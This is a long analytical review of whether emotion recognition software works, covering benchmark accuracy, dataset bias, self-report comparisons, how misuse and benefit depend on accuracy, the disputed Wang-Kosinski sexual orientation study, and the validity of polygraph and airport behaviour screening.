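*A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) compared eight programs with 14 human observers on 937 short videos. Half of the videos showed people acting an emotion on request, and the other half showed students reacting to film clips. The observers chose the expected label 72% of the time, while the programs ranged from 48% to 62%. The two best programs came close to the humans on the posed videos, but most programs did worse on the spontaneous ones.

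These products have changed since 2020, and the spontaneous half of the test also had weaknesses. The people who compiled the videos decided which emotion each student was showing, without any data to confirm their choices. They labelled 196 of the 470 videos as happiness, so a program that always answered "happiness" would have been right 42% of the time. They labelled only three as anger, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether software can spot an angry person.

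Dupré and colleagues cite earlier results for Facet, one of the eight programs, and its predecessor. Facet scored 97% on standard posed photographs but 63% on videos of people imitating real-life expressions. Its predecessor recognised 89% of intense, stereotyped expressions but only 21% of subtle ones. People's scores fell only from 88% to 79%, so they must have used information in the subtle faces that the program missed.

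*A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (Kim, Bian and Krumhuber, 2025) gives typical accuracy on spontaneous expressions as 15% to 65% for people and 50% to 70% for software. This seems to reverse the earlier result, but the ranges come from separate studies that used different faces, so they can't show whether people or software are more accurate.

Kim and colleagues also explain why these databases are an uncertain standard. The label often depends on the film clip, so a person who watched a scene meant to be amusing may get the label "amusement" even if it disgusted them. The most common way to validate the databases is to run emotion recognition software on them, which is partly circular if developers then use the same databases to test similar software.

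### The same network on a different dataset

A network's score can also collapse when the pictures come from a different collection. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, trained three leading networks on three collections of web images and tested each version on all three. The best network, POSTER++, agreed with the annotators' labels at these rates:

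| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| RAF-DB | 49% | 92% | 52% |
| ExpW | 42% | 77% | 73% |

The version trained on RAF-DB scored 92% on RAF-DB but only 49% on AffectNet. AffectNet is harder for every version, but that explains only part of the drop, since the version trained on AffectNet scored 67% there. All three collections use the same seven categories, and annotators labelled all of them. Jamróz and colleagues conclude that the average face for a given emotion differs between datasets, partly because each project had its own labelling conventions. An office with its own camera angle and lighting is in effect another dataset, without labels to check the software's accuracy against.

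Overall accuracy also hides failures on rare emotions. POSTER++ reached 73% accuracy on ExpW largely because so many of the faces are happy or neutral. The same network scored 0.50 out of 1 on a measure that weights every category equally.

### Smiles that software labels as negative

Khan and Stinson, who found that many "in-the-wild" images are posed, also looked for racial bias. They ran two networks on FairFace, a collection of photographs that annotators had labeled with each person's apparent race. In a sample of 2,650 results, they counted how many of the faces that the networks had called angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were smiling.

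Among faces that annotators saw as White, 23% of these negative results were smiles. The share was 33% for Black faces, 35% for Indian, 36% for East Asian and 38% for Southeast Asian. The differences for Latino and Middle Eastern faces were not statistically significant. The gap was wider for neutral expressions and significant for every group. Neutral expressions made up 33% of the negative results for White faces, but 51% for Black faces and 54% for Indian faces.

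Calling a smiling face angry is a mistake under any theory of emotion, so the audit is good evidence that something is wrong. But it is a poor measure of the size of the bias. Its percentages are the share of smiles among negative results, which depends on how many people in each group were smiling to begin with as well as on how often the networks mislabel a smile. If FairFace happened to contain more smiling photographs of one group, that group would have a higher share even if the networks mislabeled smiles at the same rate in every group.

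Only 4% of the training images that Khan and Stinson sampled showed people with the darkest skin tones. Adding more would probably help, but it might not be enough, because the raters who label the images may also be biased. Khan and Stinson cite research in which people judged expressions more negatively on faces of another race, and research in schools in which Black children were more likely than white children to be seen as angry. If the raters share these biases, the network will learn them from the new images they label.

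### Language models and the eyes test

General-purpose language models that accept images can do very well on tests of reading faces. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) reports how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, did on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. The test shows 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes, each with four words to choose from. GPT-4o averaged 90%, compared with 71% for 17,680 human results. On a newer version with more racially diverse faces, it scored 83%, compared with 62% for humans.

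A high score on this test doesn't necessarily mean that the model can detect what anyone feels. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues, who published the test in 2001, took the photographs from magazines and had small panels of judges decide the correct answers. The model could have learned from captioned pictures on the web which words people tend to use for a certain look around the eyes.

Another result fits this explanation. When Akben and colleagues had groups of people vote on each answer, the groups beat groups of GPT-4o runs that voted the same way. This is expected if the answer key records a popular choice, since a vote among many people is a very good way to find out what most people would say. Groups that combined people and GPT-4o did better still.

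*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) re-examines a benchmark on which vision-language models had seemed weak. Four psychology experts had rated 2,500 portraits for the intensity of 40 emotions. The benchmark's standard instructions required each model to name exactly 25 emotions per face, even if it detected fewer, and one model did no better than chance. Better methods of prompting the models and reading their answers raised agreement with the experts above the level the experts reached among themselves, so low scores can result from the test rather than the model. However, the high scores cannot reflect insight into feelings, because software generated the portraits and the people in them do not exist.

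### What the people themselves say

The clearest comparison between raters' labels and self-reports comes from speech. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained networks on podcast clips that listeners had labelled. They then tested the networks on 273 monologues, each about two minutes long, that both listeners and the speakers themselves had rated. Their measure of agreement is 1 for identical ratings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

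The audio network's estimates of how calm or excited the speaker was scored 0.48 against the listeners' ratings but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. The best text network's estimates of how positive or negative the speaker felt fell from 0.64 to 0.31. The listeners themselves scored 0.30 to 0.35 against the speakers on this second question, depending on the method. The text network therefore matched the speakers' ratings about as well as the people it had learned from did, and closer agreement with those people would not have brought it much closer to the speakers. Some of the drop may have occurred because the listeners judged clips of about 12 seconds while the speakers rated the whole monologue.

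Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for faces in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two five-minute conversations with a robot that used a language model to talk, while a neural network labelled their expressions. After each conversation, they said what they had felt. Eight of the 40 answers were "attention", and in five of those eight the network had labelled the expression "disgust".

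One different result would have changed that figure to 50% or 75%. The network also had no label for attention, so it could not have been right about any of the eight. A fairer figure covers only the conversations after which people reported an emotion on the network's list. The network was right in 23.8% of these (5 of 21, judging by the published counts), compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. Random guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time, so the study is too small to show whether the network detected anything.

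Dragut and colleagues think that people put on a "poker face" when they talk to a machine, and that the network mistook furrowed brows and still features for hostility. They acknowledge that the laboratory probably made this worse, since participants may have felt evaluated. The researchers had set the robot to evoke disgust or anger in eight of the 40 conversations, so some of the negative labels might have been briefly correct, but the network returned disgust or anger for 25 conversations.

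### Adding words, context and a personal baseline

In the same experiment, a language model read what the participants said and chose from a longer list of emotions. It matched 45% of all 40 self-reports, while answering "happiness" every time would have matched 35%. It recognised attention in only one of the eight cases, and it sometimes mistook fear in a story about the past for fear in the present. *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025), a benchmark of 19 models, also found text useful. Text scored 54.8%, almost the same as video at 55.6%, and sound scored 47.2%.

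How much people's words reveal about their feelings seems to depend on the subject. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate how personally significant each monologue was to its speaker. Agreement between the model's emotion scores and how positive or negative the speakers said they felt reached 0.8 for the most significant monologues and was close to zero for the least significant. The same model produced the significance ratings and the emotion scores, and the researchers checked only a tenth of the significance ratings by hand, so other teams should repeat the test. Still, someone talking about a parent's illness plausibly reveals more than someone discussing a hypothetical question.

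Software can also estimate feelings from the situation, without observing the person. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested models that predicted how viewers would rate their own reactions to emotional pictures. The predictions matched the ratings fairly well overall, but they overestimated intensity and were poor for anger and surprise. Adding information about the viewers' backgrounds hardly improved them.

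Adjusting for each person's baseline expression is an easier way to improve accuracy. In a study of donations to dogs, Shepelenko and colleagues subtracted each person's expression in the second before a picture appeared from their expression while they looked at it. Among the 45 people without electrodes, this raised the correlation between FaceReader's score for how pleasant they felt and their self-reports from .71 to .87. FaceReader's anger score matched reported anger only after the correction. Its scores for fear, disgust, surprise and arousal were not significantly related to self-reports with or without the correction.

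A correlation of .87 is very high, but it compares 32 pictures after averaging over all the viewers, so it doesn't show how well the software reads any one viewer. The method also requires knowing when the event began. The researchers controlled when each picture appeared, but a classroom camera can't identify the second just before a pupil got bored.

In the other group, Shepelenko and colleagues also used electrodes to record the activity of the muscle that draws the eyebrows together. This activity had a correlation of −.87 with how pleasant participants said they felt, again across picture averages. FaceReader's correlation was only .46 in that group, probably because the electrodes and tape covered part of the face. Sensors on the skin can pick up frowns too slight for a camera to detect, but few people would wear them at work.

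### What more data could fix

Some of these failures look like ordinary engineering problems. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) finds that models confuse rare emotions with common ones because words for the rare ones seldom appear in their training data. The models also make little use of the order of frames in a video, so they may miss how an expression develops. More balanced data and better designs could address both problems. Developers could also include more people with dark skin in the data, and add a label for attention so that the software can label a concentrating person as attentive instead of disgusted.

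None of this would make raters' labels a record of feelings. If raters mistake concentration for anger, more labels from the same raters will train the network to repeat the mistake with higher confidence. Developers would have to train on people's reports of their own feelings instead, and few exist. El-Tawil and colleagues knew of only two speech datasets that included such self-reports on the scales used in their study.

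The researchers' own attempt shows that training on self-reports is not a quick solution. They took networks trained on listeners' labels and trained them further on 2,411 clips of acted conversations labelled with the speakers' self-reports. On the monologues, one text network then predicted how positive or negative speakers felt slightly better (0.34, up from 0.32) and the other slightly worse. The audio network's score fell from 0.26 to 0.04. The researchers suspect that what the networks learned from acted speech does not carry over to natural speech, so a large set of natural recordings might work better.

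Even with perfect labels, software could not tell a calm worker from a furious one if both had the same blank expression. A network trained on honest self-reports could at least learn that a blank face is compatible with many feelings, and give each of them a low score. Low scores would be better than confident errors, though software that returned them might be hard to sell.

### When people are wrong about themselves

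Self-reports can be inaccurate too, because people may misremember a feeling or give the answer that sounds best. Kim and colleagues note that many researchers therefore consider observers' consensus more objective. Describing a five-minute conversation in a single word also leaves out most of what happened.

The timing of self-ratings also matters. In the monologue dataset, speakers rated themselves just after speaking. Speakers in the acted conversations rated themselves after watching their own recordings, and their ratings agreed much better with those of outside raters (0.78 for how positive or negative they felt, compared with about 0.3). The acting may explain part of this. But people who watch recordings of themselves can also judge themselves as an observer would, so the higher agreement may be weak evidence of what they felt at the time.

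*Visual Affect Analysis* notes that "arousal" combines bodily activation, alertness and a sense of energy. If speakers and listeners understood the term differently, the scale's ambiguity partly explains the audio network's score of 0.03.

Critics of emotion recognition therefore cannot treat every mismatch with a self-report as an error by the software. But random mistakes in the reports are unlikely to hide a strong connection. If the facial measure has no random error of its own, the correlation that researchers observe is

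$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of the self-reports}}$$

The meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols found an average correlation of .30 between faces and feelings. If self-reports of feelings had a reliability of .70, the true correlation would be about .36. For the true correlation to be .80, the reliability would have to be about .14, which would make the self-reports mostly noise.

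Systematic errors in self-reports are harder to rule out. A worker may deny being angry because the manager will see the answer, in which case the software's reading of the face could be right despite contradicting the self-report. To show this, a vendor would need other evidence, such as what the worker does next or brain activity. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) reports that an AI model captured the way the brain organises emotions more accurately than people's self-reports did. However, researchers usually need self-reports to learn which brain patterns go with which feelings, so errors in self-reports can affect this evidence too.

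Because self-reports are weak evidence, the vendor also loses the most direct way to show that its product works. Suppose the software labels a worker as disgusted during a meeting and she says she was concentrating. She could be lying or mistaken. But an employer who believes the software over her needs a reason to think it is right more often than she is, and the software's agreement with raters does not provide one.

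## How benefits and misuse change as accuracy changes

An employer may also act on a reading without a good reason to trust it. Whether the reading has to be right depends on the employer's purpose. A company trying to identify workers who secretly oppose its management needs software that finds them more often than chance would, but a manager who already wants to dismiss someone can put a bad score in the file even if it is wrong.

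Weak validity lowers the risk of only some misuses. It also reduces benefits unevenly, though most of the benefits people hope for depend on accuracy.

### What each use depends on

A government that wants to expose hidden dissent depends on correct readings. Intimidation works if people believe the machine, as the bogus pipeline experiments suggest, and a pretext requires only an output that an official can point to. Wrongful suspicion comes from errors, so it becomes more common as the software gets worse. Benefits can depend on the same things:

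| What the use depends on | Misuse | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A correct reading | Exposing hidden dissent | Finding a worker who hides distress |
| Belief in the reading | Frightening people into silence or confession | More candid answers to a health survey |
| Any output at all | A pretext for a search or dismissal | A reminder to check on someone |
| A wrong reading | Suspicion of someone who has done nothing | Very rare |

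Mistakes seldom help anyone, although a worker whom the software wrongly calls distressed might be glad of a day off.

Some benefits don't require correct readings. The glasses for autistic children may have helped by getting the children to look at faces, and PainChek's checklist makes a carer examine the resident whatever the camera detects. But people can get benefits like these without emotion recognition. For example, a manager who needs a reminder to check on staff could pick names at random.

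An emotion reader that doesn't work is more useful to people who want to control others than to people who want to help them, because it still looks like a measurement, which intimidation and pretext require. A police officer could not justify a search by drawing names from a hat, but might justify one by citing the emotion reader's output. It is uncertain how much the technology adds, because officials can already use polygraphs and anonymous tips for these purposes.

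### Ten thousand employees

Suppose 500 of a company's 10,000 employees are disaffected, meaning they have privately turned against its management. A weak emotion recognition system flags 30% of the disaffected employees and 25% of the rest. A strong one flags 90% of the disaffected employees and 5% of the rest.

| | Weak reader | Strong reader |
|---|---|---|
| Disaffected employees flagged | 150 | 450 |
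| Other employees flagged | 2,375 | 475 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 5.9% | 48.6% |
| Disaffected employees missed | 350 | 50 |

The people the weak reader flags are barely more likely to be disaffected than staff in general, 5% of whom are disaffected. Even the strong reader is wrong about slightly more than half of the people it flags.

Suppose the company wants to help and offers everyone flagged an hour with a counsellor. With the weak reader, the counsellors would spend about 17 hours for each disaffected employee they reached, compared with 20 if they picked employees at random. With the strong reader, they would spend about two hours.

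Now suppose the company wants to get rid of dissenters and dismisses everyone flagged. With the weak reader, it would dismiss a quarter of its workforce and still miss 350 of the 500 dissenters. With the strong reader, it would dismiss 925 people, including 450 dissenters. Better accuracy cuts wrongful dismissals by four fifths, but three times as many dissenters lose their jobs. The company is also more likely to try this with the strong reader, because it would lose fewer employees.

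Whether to act on a flag also depends on how the gain from a correct one compares with the cost of a wrong one. Acting on the weak reader's flags is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 15.8 times the cost, since there are 2,375 wrong flags and 150 correct ones. Among the employees it does not flag, 7,125 are content and 350 are disaffected, so approaching them too is worthwhile if the gain is more than 20.4 times the cost:

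$$\frac{2{,}375}{150} \approx 15.8 \qquad\qquad \frac{7{,}125}{350} \approx 20.4$$

The weak reader can therefore improve the company's decision only if the ratio falls between 15.8 and 20.4. Below that range the company should approach nobody, and above it everyone. For the strong reader, the range is about 1.1 to 180.

People who hunt dissenters can do the same calculation, but they may count only their own losses. A company that dismisses a loyal worker has to replace them, while an unaccountable secret police force loses almost nothing by detaining the wrong person. If the police had room for only 100 of the people flagged, they would catch about 6 dissenters with the weak reader and 49 with the strong one, compared with 5 if they picked people at random. The weak reader hardly helps them, but they may still use it, and about 94 of the 100 people they detained would not be dissenters.

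Intimidation may not change, because the employees see the cameras and hear the company's announcement but probably never learn the error rates. Pretexts may not become much harder to find either. The strong reader flags a loyal worker in only 5% of readings, but a manager who wants a flag can keep taking readings until one appears, just as a pupil scored in every lesson will probably be flagged eventually. The strong reader's good reputation would also make that flag harder to dispute.

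### Claims that cannot both be true

A critic who says the weak reader is no use to a counsellor cannot also warn that it will reveal who the dissenters are, because the counsellor and the dissenters' enemies depend on the same 150 correct flags. Likewise, a vendor who advertises the strong reader's accuracy cannot dismiss the exposure of dissenters as unrealistic. A critic can, however, argue that the weak reader is too inaccurate to help and still does harm, because it wrongly flags 2,375 people and can frighten the rest.

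This test applies only to claims about the same product, task and group of people. Cohn therefore doesn't contradict himself by distinguishing the clinic from the street, nor does Prégent by worrying about an accurate successor to today's products. A critic can also doubt every reading of an individual and still worry about averages, because a government could average the readings of a crowd's faces, learn that a speech had gone badly, and write a more effective speech.

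A comparison of benefit and misuse must also use the same definition of "too weak" for both. A counsellor who wants to reach all 500 disaffected employees needs a system that misses few of them. Someone who wants to punish ten dissenters as a warning to others needs only ten correct names, and may not care how many other dissenters the system misses.

### Sexual orientation in photographs

The same questions arose in a dispute about another kind of face-reading software. In 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that a computer could tell gay people from straight people by their photographs. Their study, published in a leading psychology journal in 2018, used 35,326 pictures of white Americans from a dating website. An existing facial recognition network turned each face into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model learned to predict from those numbers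 whether the person was looking for a man or a woman.

Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the model picked out the gay man 81% of the time. Its accuracy for women was 71%. With five photographs of each person, its accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

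Kosinski and Wang presented this result as a warning. In *Author Note*, a reply to their critics, they say they were "terrified" by it and wanted gay people and policymakers to know that widely used software could expose people's sexual orientation. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Simmons, 2021), Kosinski acknowledged that such studies inform dictators as well as the public.

Two American LGBT rights groups, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, called the study junk science. As Thorpe reported for Bustle, GLAAD's Jim Halloran said that technology "cannot identify someone's sexual orientation" and that the model had only found a pattern among some openly gay white people on dating sites. The groups also warned of persecution. Wang and Kosinski replied that the groups were contradicting themselves, because a regime could not use the technology to find gay people if it did not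 work.

The groups' position mostly passes the consistency test. The statement quoted in SBS's *LGBT+ groups call out study that says sexual orientation can be detected* describes a hypothetical brutal regime persecuting people "they believed to be gay". That could happen even if the software didn't work, as long as the regime trusted it or wanted an excuse. In PinkNews' *Artificial Intelligence that can tell if you're gay is 'dangerous and flawed'* (2017), Halloran warns that the findings could harm straight people who are "inaccurately outed", and a bad detector would certainly do that. He also warns of harm to gay people in places where coming out is dangerous. This second warning is harder to reconcile with the claim that the technology cannot work, although a regime that picked people at random would catch some gay people too.

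### What the model had learned

Wang and Kosinski argued that gay men's faces tend to be more feminine and lesbians' faces more masculine, which they linked to a theory about prenatal hormones. According to Andrews and colleagues, Wang and Kosinski tested this by training a second network to tell men from women and using its estimate of how likely a face was to be female as a measure of femininity. That estimate could also reflect make-up or hair.

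In 2018, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell proposed a simpler explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They used a survey of 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits to compare pairs of women, one lesbian and one straight. Guessing that the woman who wore eyeshadow was straight, and tossing a coin when both or neither wore it, was right 63% of the time. Adding six more yes/no questions, about things such as hair length, glasses and working outdoors, raised the accuracy to 70%, almost the same as the network's 71%. They also suggested that straight men tend to take selfies from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller.

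The survey proves that style and habits contain enough information to match the network's score for women, but not that the network used that information. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give no comparable figure for men, whom the network classified better. Kosinski and Wang answer that the outline of the face alone was over 70% accurate for men and over 60% for women, but the outline of a face in a selfie also depends on the camera angle.

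John Leuner, then a master's student at the University of Pretoria, repeated the experiment with 20,910 photographs from other dating profiles. In *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019), he reports scores of 68% for men and 77% for women, whereas the original model did better on men. He also reduced each picture to a 5 by 5 grid of coloured squares, in which nobody could recognise a face. A model trained on these grids still scored 63% for men and 72% for women, about the same as his model based on face shape.

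Leuner found only weak correlations between sexual orientation and head angle, and balancing the men's photographs for facial hair hardly changed the score. He also tested three pairs of self-portraits in which the critics had made themselves look stereotypically gay in one picture and straight in the other. His models gave both pictures of each person the same label. This is some evidence that glasses or make-up do not explain everything, but three people are far too few to settle it, their photographs had similar lighting and backgrounds, and Leuner leaves the cause open.

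Dawei Wang (2022) later found strong evidence, in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, that the way people present themselves affects predictions of their sexual orientation from photographs. Wang covered more and more of each photograph, and even a thin border of background predicted orientation better than chance. The brightness of red, green and blue in the picture also predicted it better than chance. On average, gay men had uploaded brighter photographs than straight men.

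Gelman's *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (2024) also raises serious doubt about the original figures. It publishes an anonymous reanalysis of the data that Wang and Kosinski had put online. When the reanalysts shuffled the data and repeated the procedure for selecting photographs, every score fell below 57%. Andrew Gelman, the statistician who posted their findings, had not checked them himself. Wang and Kosinski had also added some random noise to the online data to protect people's identities, but they said this would change the results only minimally. If the reanalysis is right, the 81% and 71% figures are unreliable. Leuner's results would still suggest that dating photographs contain some information about orientation, since he collected his own photographs.

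### Who could be exposed

If the model relies on grooming and lighting, its results are not evidence that faces reveal sexual orientation, but it could still expose people. Kosinski and Wang say that many choices about style are unconscious and that hiding them might mean changing one's way of life. Dawei Wang adds that blurring or masking a photograph doesn't reliably protect the person in it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that there are privacy concerns but think they have more to do with mass surveillance than with AI.

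Whether the model detects style or face shape affects who is at risk. Users of a dating website have already stated whom they are looking for, so a regime could simply read their profiles. People who keep their orientation secret have the most to lose, and none of these studies tested the software on them. If the model detects a style that openly gay people share, it may miss a gay person who avoids it and wrongly flag a straight man who likes bright photographs. If it detected face shape, hiding would be harder. The Facebook test that Wang and Kosinski cite in their defence doesn't settle this, because the gay men in it were identified partly by their "likes" for pages such as "I love being gay".

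Low base rates also make it hard to identify members of a minority. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) suppose that 4% of people are gay and that a detector correctly classifies 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people. Only 27% of the people it flagged as gay would be gay. They conclude that nothing in Wang and Kosinski's results suggests that more than half of the people flagged in the general population would be gay.

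Kosinski and Wang's example gives a different impression because it changes how many people the user flags. They take 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a model with a score of 91%. Of the 100 men the model ranks as most likely to be gay, 47 are gay, and of the top ten, nine are. The example assumes that the model has five photographs of each man and works as well on this group as it did on the dating website. If so, a regime looking for a few victims could work from the top of the list and seldom be wrong, while one that wanted to find all 70 would accuse many straight men. Kosinski and Wang are right that a detector that makes many errors overall can still be dangerous, but they have not shown that theirs would be this accurate for men who hide their sexuality.

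The other misuses depend less on these details. Leuner writes that the idea of a government with this ability is enough to frighten the people it might target. He also cites the psychologist Alexander Todorov, who argued that merely talking about such software might encourage repressive governments to try it, even if it doesn't work. Kosinski told Simmons that start-ups selling these services are "actually, onto something", the kind of endorsement critics of criti-hype object to. A regime could quote him to make its software look more credible, regardless of what the software detected.

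Newer AI models can depict stereotypes of gay people even when they refuse to judge whether someone is gay. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked one image model from Google and one from OpenAI whether the person in a picture was gay or straight, and both consistently refused to answer. When asked to alter the face to "look gay" or "look straight", however, Google's model almost always complied and OpenAI's did so in most cases. Another program could then tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones 83% to 88% of the time. These scores measure how consistently the models apply a stereotype, not anyone's orientation, because all the original faces were computer-generated.

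### When an assessment assumes that the tool works

People who assess a dual-use capability often begin by asking what good and bad actors could do with it if it worked. An assessor who assumed the company had the strong reader might weigh help for 450 employees against the exposure of the same 450, and recommend selling it only to employers with good intentions. If the product is actually the weak reader, almost all the help disappears, and restricting sales will not stop well-meaning employers from wrongly flagging 2,375 people.

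The assessor should first ask what each use depends on, then look for evidence about accuracy in the people concerned, at a realistic base rate. The replications show that Sharma's label "impossible" is too strong for photographs that people choose and post themselves. For people who hide their orientation, the evidence is missing, and an assessor could reasonably assume neither that the software works nor that it fails.

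Whether the method works also affects what researchers should publish. *Responsible Dissemination in Sexual Orientation Research* (De Block and Conix, 2022) uses the dispute to argue for limits on spreading some applied research about homosexuality. Keeping a working method secret could keep a regime from using it. If the method fails, publishing its error rates would make it less frightening and less convincing as a pretext, while secrecy would leave the sellers' claims unanswered. Kosinski says start-ups had filed patents for such services by 2012, so silence from researchers would not have kept the idea from them.

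Whether a tool works and whether anyone should use it are separate questions. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) treats them separately for software that guesses people's gender. It argues that assigning a gender to an individual is illegitimate, partly because doing so gives governments and companies more control over people. That objection would apply even if the guess were correct.

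Nobody has measured how much misuse of emotion recognition depends on correct readings and how much on fear, pretexts or mistakes, so it would be wrong to conclude that weak tools do more harm overall than strong ones. But an assessor who lowers their estimate of a tool's benefits because the tool is weak should not lower their estimate of every misuse by the same amount.

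## Detecting lies and hostile intent in people

Governments were using the polygraph, a test of disputed validity, on their own staff long before anyone sold emotion recognition software. A police officer in Berkeley, California, invented the modern version a little over a century ago (Michigan Public, 2025), and MIT Technology Review has put the number of screenings at more than 2.5 million a year. The machine records heart rate and other bodily processes while an examiner asks questions. The examiner then infers from the charts whether the person is lying. This is a reverse inference, like inferring anger from a scowl.

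### Why lies are hard to measure

A witness who misremembers a date is wrong but isn't lying, so a lie detector has to reveal something about the speaker's state of mind. Fear of getting caught can raise a liar's heart rate, but an honest person may be just as afraid that nobody will believe them. The psychologist David Lykken, a prominent critic of polygraph testing, explained that no set of bodily responses is unique to deception, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

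The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviews the science behind polygraph screening. It cites evidence that some truthful people, including members of stigmatised groups and people whom others already believe to be guilty, respond the way examiners expect liars to respond.

How specific the question is also matters. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer. Agencies that screen their staff have no particular incident to ask about, so they ask broader questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An employee who once complained to a spouse about a tense meeting may not know whether that counts, and may feel deceptive while telling the truth.

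To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers have to know who lied. In the laboratory, they can have volunteers commit a mock crime and deny it, but these volunteers are lying on instruction and lose little if caught. Real suspects have much more to lose, but researchers often cannot establish whether they lied. A confession may show that a suspect lied, but suspects sometimes confess because they failed the polygraph. If a liar passes and never confesses, the error may not appear in the data.

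A National Research Council committee relied on 57 studies of the polygraph. In 52 sets of laboratory data, it found a median accuracy index of 0.86, which means that a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person about 86% of the time. Polygraph charts therefore contain information about lying, at least when volunteers lie about a specific incident and have no training in beating the test. The committee thought that the 57 studies almost certainly overstated the polygraph's accuracy in real investigations.

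Hostile intent is harder to study than lying about the past. Investigators can sometimes find evidence that someone lied about the past, such as a missing file. But if police stop a passenger who may have been planning an attack, no attack happens whether or not the police were right. Even a passenger who was planning one might have changed their mind.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The committee illustrated the problem of screening with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it expected from real polygraph tests. It then calculated the results at a sensitive threshold, where mild signs of deception are enough to fail someone, and at a lenient one, which requires much stronger signs.

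| | Sensitive threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

At the sensitive threshold, the test catches eight spies but also fails about 200 loyal employees for each one. The reason is the low base rate. The test fails 80% of spies and only 16% of loyal employees, but just one employee in a thousand is a spy:

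$$p(\text{spy} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.001}{0.80 \times 0.001 + 0.16 \times 0.999} \approx 0.005$$

So only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. For half of them to be spies, the test would have to fail only eight loyal employees while still catching eight spies. That means cutting its false positive rate from 16% to 0.08%, which modest improvements in sensors or scoring would not achieve.

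The lenient threshold gives the right result for 99.5% of employees, but an examiner who passed everyone without testing anyone would be right 99.9% of the time. Passing the lenient test also barely lowers the probability that an employee is a spy, from 0.1% before the test to 0.08% after it (eight of the 9,959 who pass).

Even so, the National Research Council found a widespread belief among security officials that passing a polygraph test clears a person of suspicion. Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. The committee thought that three polygraph tests during 15 years of spying would probably not have exposed him before he had done considerable damage, even if he had not tried to beat them. The table also assumes that nobody learns to control their responses, though spies have the strongest reasons to do so.

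Failing the same test is much better evidence of guilt in a criminal investigation. If half of 10,000 suspects were guilty, 83% of those who failed at the sensitive threshold would be guilty, and 98% of those who failed at the lenient one. A detective could therefore have good reason to trust the polygraph, even though most of the staff who failed it in a security screening would be innocent.

Investigators can sometimes test whether someone knows a secret detail instead of whether they are lying. If only the culprit and the police know which room a weapon was in, an examiner can name several rooms and look for a stronger response to the right one. Lykken supported such tests of guilty knowledge, and the committee suggested that they might identify members of al-Qaeda by their knowledge of its training camps. These tests don't work for routine screening, because the examiner has no secret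 detail to ask about.

### Getting admissions without detecting lies

The committee distinguished the polygraph's validity from its usefulness. An employee who expects the machine to reveal a lie may admit to taking documents home, and the agency gains true information even if the charts are worthless. The committee thought polygraph screening probably had some value of this kind, which it attributed to people's beliefs about the test.

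According to the Federation of American Scientists, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, described the method behind machines that are supposed to detect lies from stress in the voice as "useless". The group joked that a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil would be cheaper and could still make people more truthful. The bogus pipeline experiments suggest that such a box might work.

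But admissions are a poor test of a lie detector. The committee noted that people may confess to something the question wasn't meant to uncover, and that agencies could record this as either a success or a failure. An agency that counts every admission as a success will think its machine is accurate, even if most of the people who confessed had done nothing serious.

People who trust the polygraph can also do harm by acting on its errors. At one point, the CIA had several hundred officers with unresolved polygraph results and effectively suspended them, sometimes for years. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. If agencies used it anyway, a failed test should lead only to further investigation and never be the basis for a decision about someone's job.

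### Behaviour detection at airports

In 2003, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), a programme that tried to identify dangerous passengers by watching their behaviour. By 2012, it had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports. The officers learned 94 indicators, including signs of stress, fear and deception. Working in pairs, they watched the queue and gave passengers points for the signs they saw, usually in less than 30 seconds per person. Passengers with enough points were searched and casually questioned, and if their score then reached a higher threshold, the officers called the police.

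The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed SPOT in *Aviation Security* (2013), when the programme had already cost about $900 million. It looked at four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies. In those studies, people who tried to detect lies from behaviour were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. One of the analyses found that people trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better than anyone else. Another found that liars tend to move their hands and feet less, although most people expect them to fidget.

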